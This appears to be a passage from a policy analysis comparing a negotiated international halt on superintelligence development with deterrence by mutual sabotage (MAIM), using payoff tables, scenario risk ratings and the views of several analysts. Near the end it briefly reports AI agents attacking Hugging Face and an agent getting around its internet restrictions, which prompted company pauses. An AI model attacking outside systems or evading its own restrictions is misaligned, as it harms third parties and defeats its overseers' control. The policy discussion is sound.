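
| Payoff for a cheat who gets caught | Detection needed if success is worth 5 | Detection needed if success is worth 21 |
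|---|---|---|
| 3 (loses only what a halt would have cost) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 (the race resumes) | 50% | 90% |
| −5 (sabotage and sanctions) | 20% | 69% |
| −20 (serious risk of war) | 8% | 44% |

The top row is RAND's case: if being attacked would leave a racer no worse off than halting, only certain detection will deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined racer would end up worse off than if it had halted. It would have to spend heavily on defending its sites, which would slow its research, and it would face rising pressure at each step. They add that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a project, because it would push the racer towards less dangerous methods.

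The lower rows support their case only if rivals expect the punishment to follow. If a cheat expected a 25 per cent chance of the worst outcome and a 75 per cent chance that the race would resume, the average payoff from getting caught would be −4.25. If the prize were 21, inspectors would still need a 71 per cent chance of detection to deter cheating.

### Can anyone see the red line?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. Satellites can't show whether the AI inside a data centre has started to improve itself. A state could attack an ordinary project by mistake, or notice a dangerous one too late to act.

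David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI agreement, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could set earlier red lines if it proved faster. They added that a red line need not be exact. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without stating how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat.

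A vague red line works better for a sudden event than for a gradual process. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, but Anthropic and OpenAI already use their models for much of their research, and the share that people do could shrink a little each month. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* calls this risk "salami-slicing", since the leader might never take a step big enough to provoke a response. It adds that a rival could start with small acts of sabotage to show where its limits were.

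Some critics doubt there would be a decisive moment. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, disputes the comparison with nuclear deterrence. He and Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart, which makes a decisive lead less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursive AI improvement could turn a few months into an unbridgeable gap. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, and to take years to bring practical advantages in fields such as biology.

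He proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, prepare their societies for attacks and accidents, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise recommends neither racing to win nor restricting the pace. Resilience could limit the damage from a cyberattack or an engineered disease, but it would do much less against the loss of control that MIRI fears, because both countries would keep building more capable AI.

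Mazarr's plan could also hinder a halt. He suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the American AI system so that a first strike could not destroy it. Inspectors would then have more trouble counting chips, and other governments would suspect covert projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a related danger for MAIM, which is that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike.

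Delaney, despite his earlier criticism, gives MAIM a moderate chance of happening. He divides it into three claims about a case in which America leads:

1. China expects American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely (70 per cent).
2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (60 per cent).

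Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 per cent. They are one person's judgement, and they aren't fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected Washington to escalate. A 25 per cent chance of delay is also modest for a strategy meant to replace a treaty, especially as the delay could be as short as six months, while *A Narrow Path* aims for 20 years.

### A halt and deterrence side by side

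| | Negotiated halt on MIRI's terms | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What each side must detect | Chip clusters, training runs above a set size, banned research | How close a rival is to superintelligence, especially AI that does its own research |
| What follows a suspicion | A complaint, an explanation within five days, perhaps an inspection | More spying, then possibly sabotage |
| How it could escalate | The agreement collapses and the race resumes; a member uses Article XII | The target retaliates, and the conflict spreads |
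| What it leaves in place | Existing models on monitored chips | Growing stocks of chips and better models, up to an uncertain limit |

A halt requires far more inspection than deterrence, but checking whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP is easier than judging whether a project is "close to superintelligence", which intelligence agencies could get badly wrong in either direction. The agreement also allows time for an innocent explanation before anyone acts.

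The two strategies also lead to different kinds of AI. As Delaney presents it, the case for MAIM is that both countries would slowly raise their capabilities together while each could still sabotage the other. That could end in jointly developed superintelligence, and MAIM sets no boundary around tool AI. MIRI's agreement would freeze capabilities at about their present level until both governments decided otherwise. Deterrence would therefore suit someone who mainly fears domination by a single country much better than someone who thinks nobody can control superintelligence.

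Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures and rate the risks of each. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the ability to stop AI development and then use it. In a "US National Project", the United States races to control AI worldwide. In "Light-Touch", private companies develop AI with little regulation, much as they do now. "Threat of Sabotage" is close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

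| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. The table gives the judgements of two MIRI researchers who favour a halt. The low risk of war in the top row depends on members joining willingly. If a coalition had to bomb a country to keep it from building superintelligence, the risk of war would be closer to that in the bottom row.

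Barnett and Scher call their favoured scenario difficult to implement and incomplete, and they list "slow AI benefits" among its drawbacks. But the off switch has some value even if talks never produce a halt, because a government that can find and stop large clusters could use that power against terrorists or in an emergency.

### Alternative, stage or enforcement

Deterrence is weakest as a permanent alternative to a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect it to hold for "some years", until governments can move to a more verifiable system. As chips spread and methods improve, projects will become smaller and harder to see, making them harder to sabotage as well as to inspect. The threat of sabotage would also have to survive changes of government and recurring crises over other issues, such as Taiwan.

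Deterrence is more plausible as a stage on the way to an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments won't accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would give them one. Barnett and Scher suggest that credible promises of non-aggression or a sharing of benefits might turn a regime of threats into an off switch. The Cuban missile crisis offers some support, since it made the United States and the Soviet Union more willing to agree to a test ban.

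Threats of attack could also make a treaty harder to reach. A country that expected attacks on its data centres might build hidden ones, and Scher and colleagues warn that secret state facilities could undermine a later agreement. Whether deterrence leads to a treaty therefore depends on governments offering inspections early, before they have invested in hiding or hardening their sites.

The agreement already uses deterrence as its last means of enforcement. Article XII permits much the same acts that MAIM threatens, but the agreement adds a measurable limit, a complaints procedure and a promise by members not to retaliate. Both superpowers would also know from its register where the largest clusters were. Attacks should therefore be less likely, because each government would have better information and more ways to object before using force.

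This would be real, though violent, enforcement against a smaller country. Between the United States and China, Article XII would add little to what each could already threaten. Either could damage the other's AI industry and either could respond with nuclear weapons, so fear of escalation would still be the main restraint on both. The RAND objections apply to the treaty in that case too. The agreement can reduce how often one superpower has to decide whether to punish the other, but it can't guarantee that either would dare to do so.

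### Voluntary pacing and the White House accord

Weaker substitutes would buy some time without a treaty or a threat. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out four plans for different levels of political will. Plan A is a strong international agreement. In Plan B, the American government helps to secure a lead of roughly one to three years and spends it on safety. Plan C relies on a leading company willing to use up its own lead of some months. In Plan D, the company is unwilling, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can with a small share of the computing power.

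Under the logic of MAIM, China would have most reason to fear a US lead of one to three years, so under Plan B sabotage might be most likely during the time reserved for safety. Barnett and Scher list avoiding war among the challenges of a US National Project for the same reason. Plan C avoids most of this risk, but the American lead over China was perhaps eight months in 2026, and the gaps between American companies are smaller.

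Events in 2026 most resembled Plan C. Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Coordinating on pace is harder because it requires rivals to hold back together, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Aguirre's request might provoke the same claims.

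Companies stopped some work on their own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused more work after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

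These pauses show that a large laboratory can stop quickly when its managers want it to. But two weeks is about a tenth of the 145-day training run in the licensing example, and the companies chose the length of the pauses and the conditions for resuming. The pauses also followed incidents, so they offer little protection against an irreversible first failure.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It sets no ceiling on training and includes no Chinese company.

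The accord could still be useful if talks with China resume. Auditors who had worked inside American laboratories for a year would know what records a foreign inspector should ask for, and companies would be used to having outsiders on the premises. The auditors could also confirm to other companies that a rival had paused, but the signatories would have to let them publish their findings, including when a company had broken its own rules.
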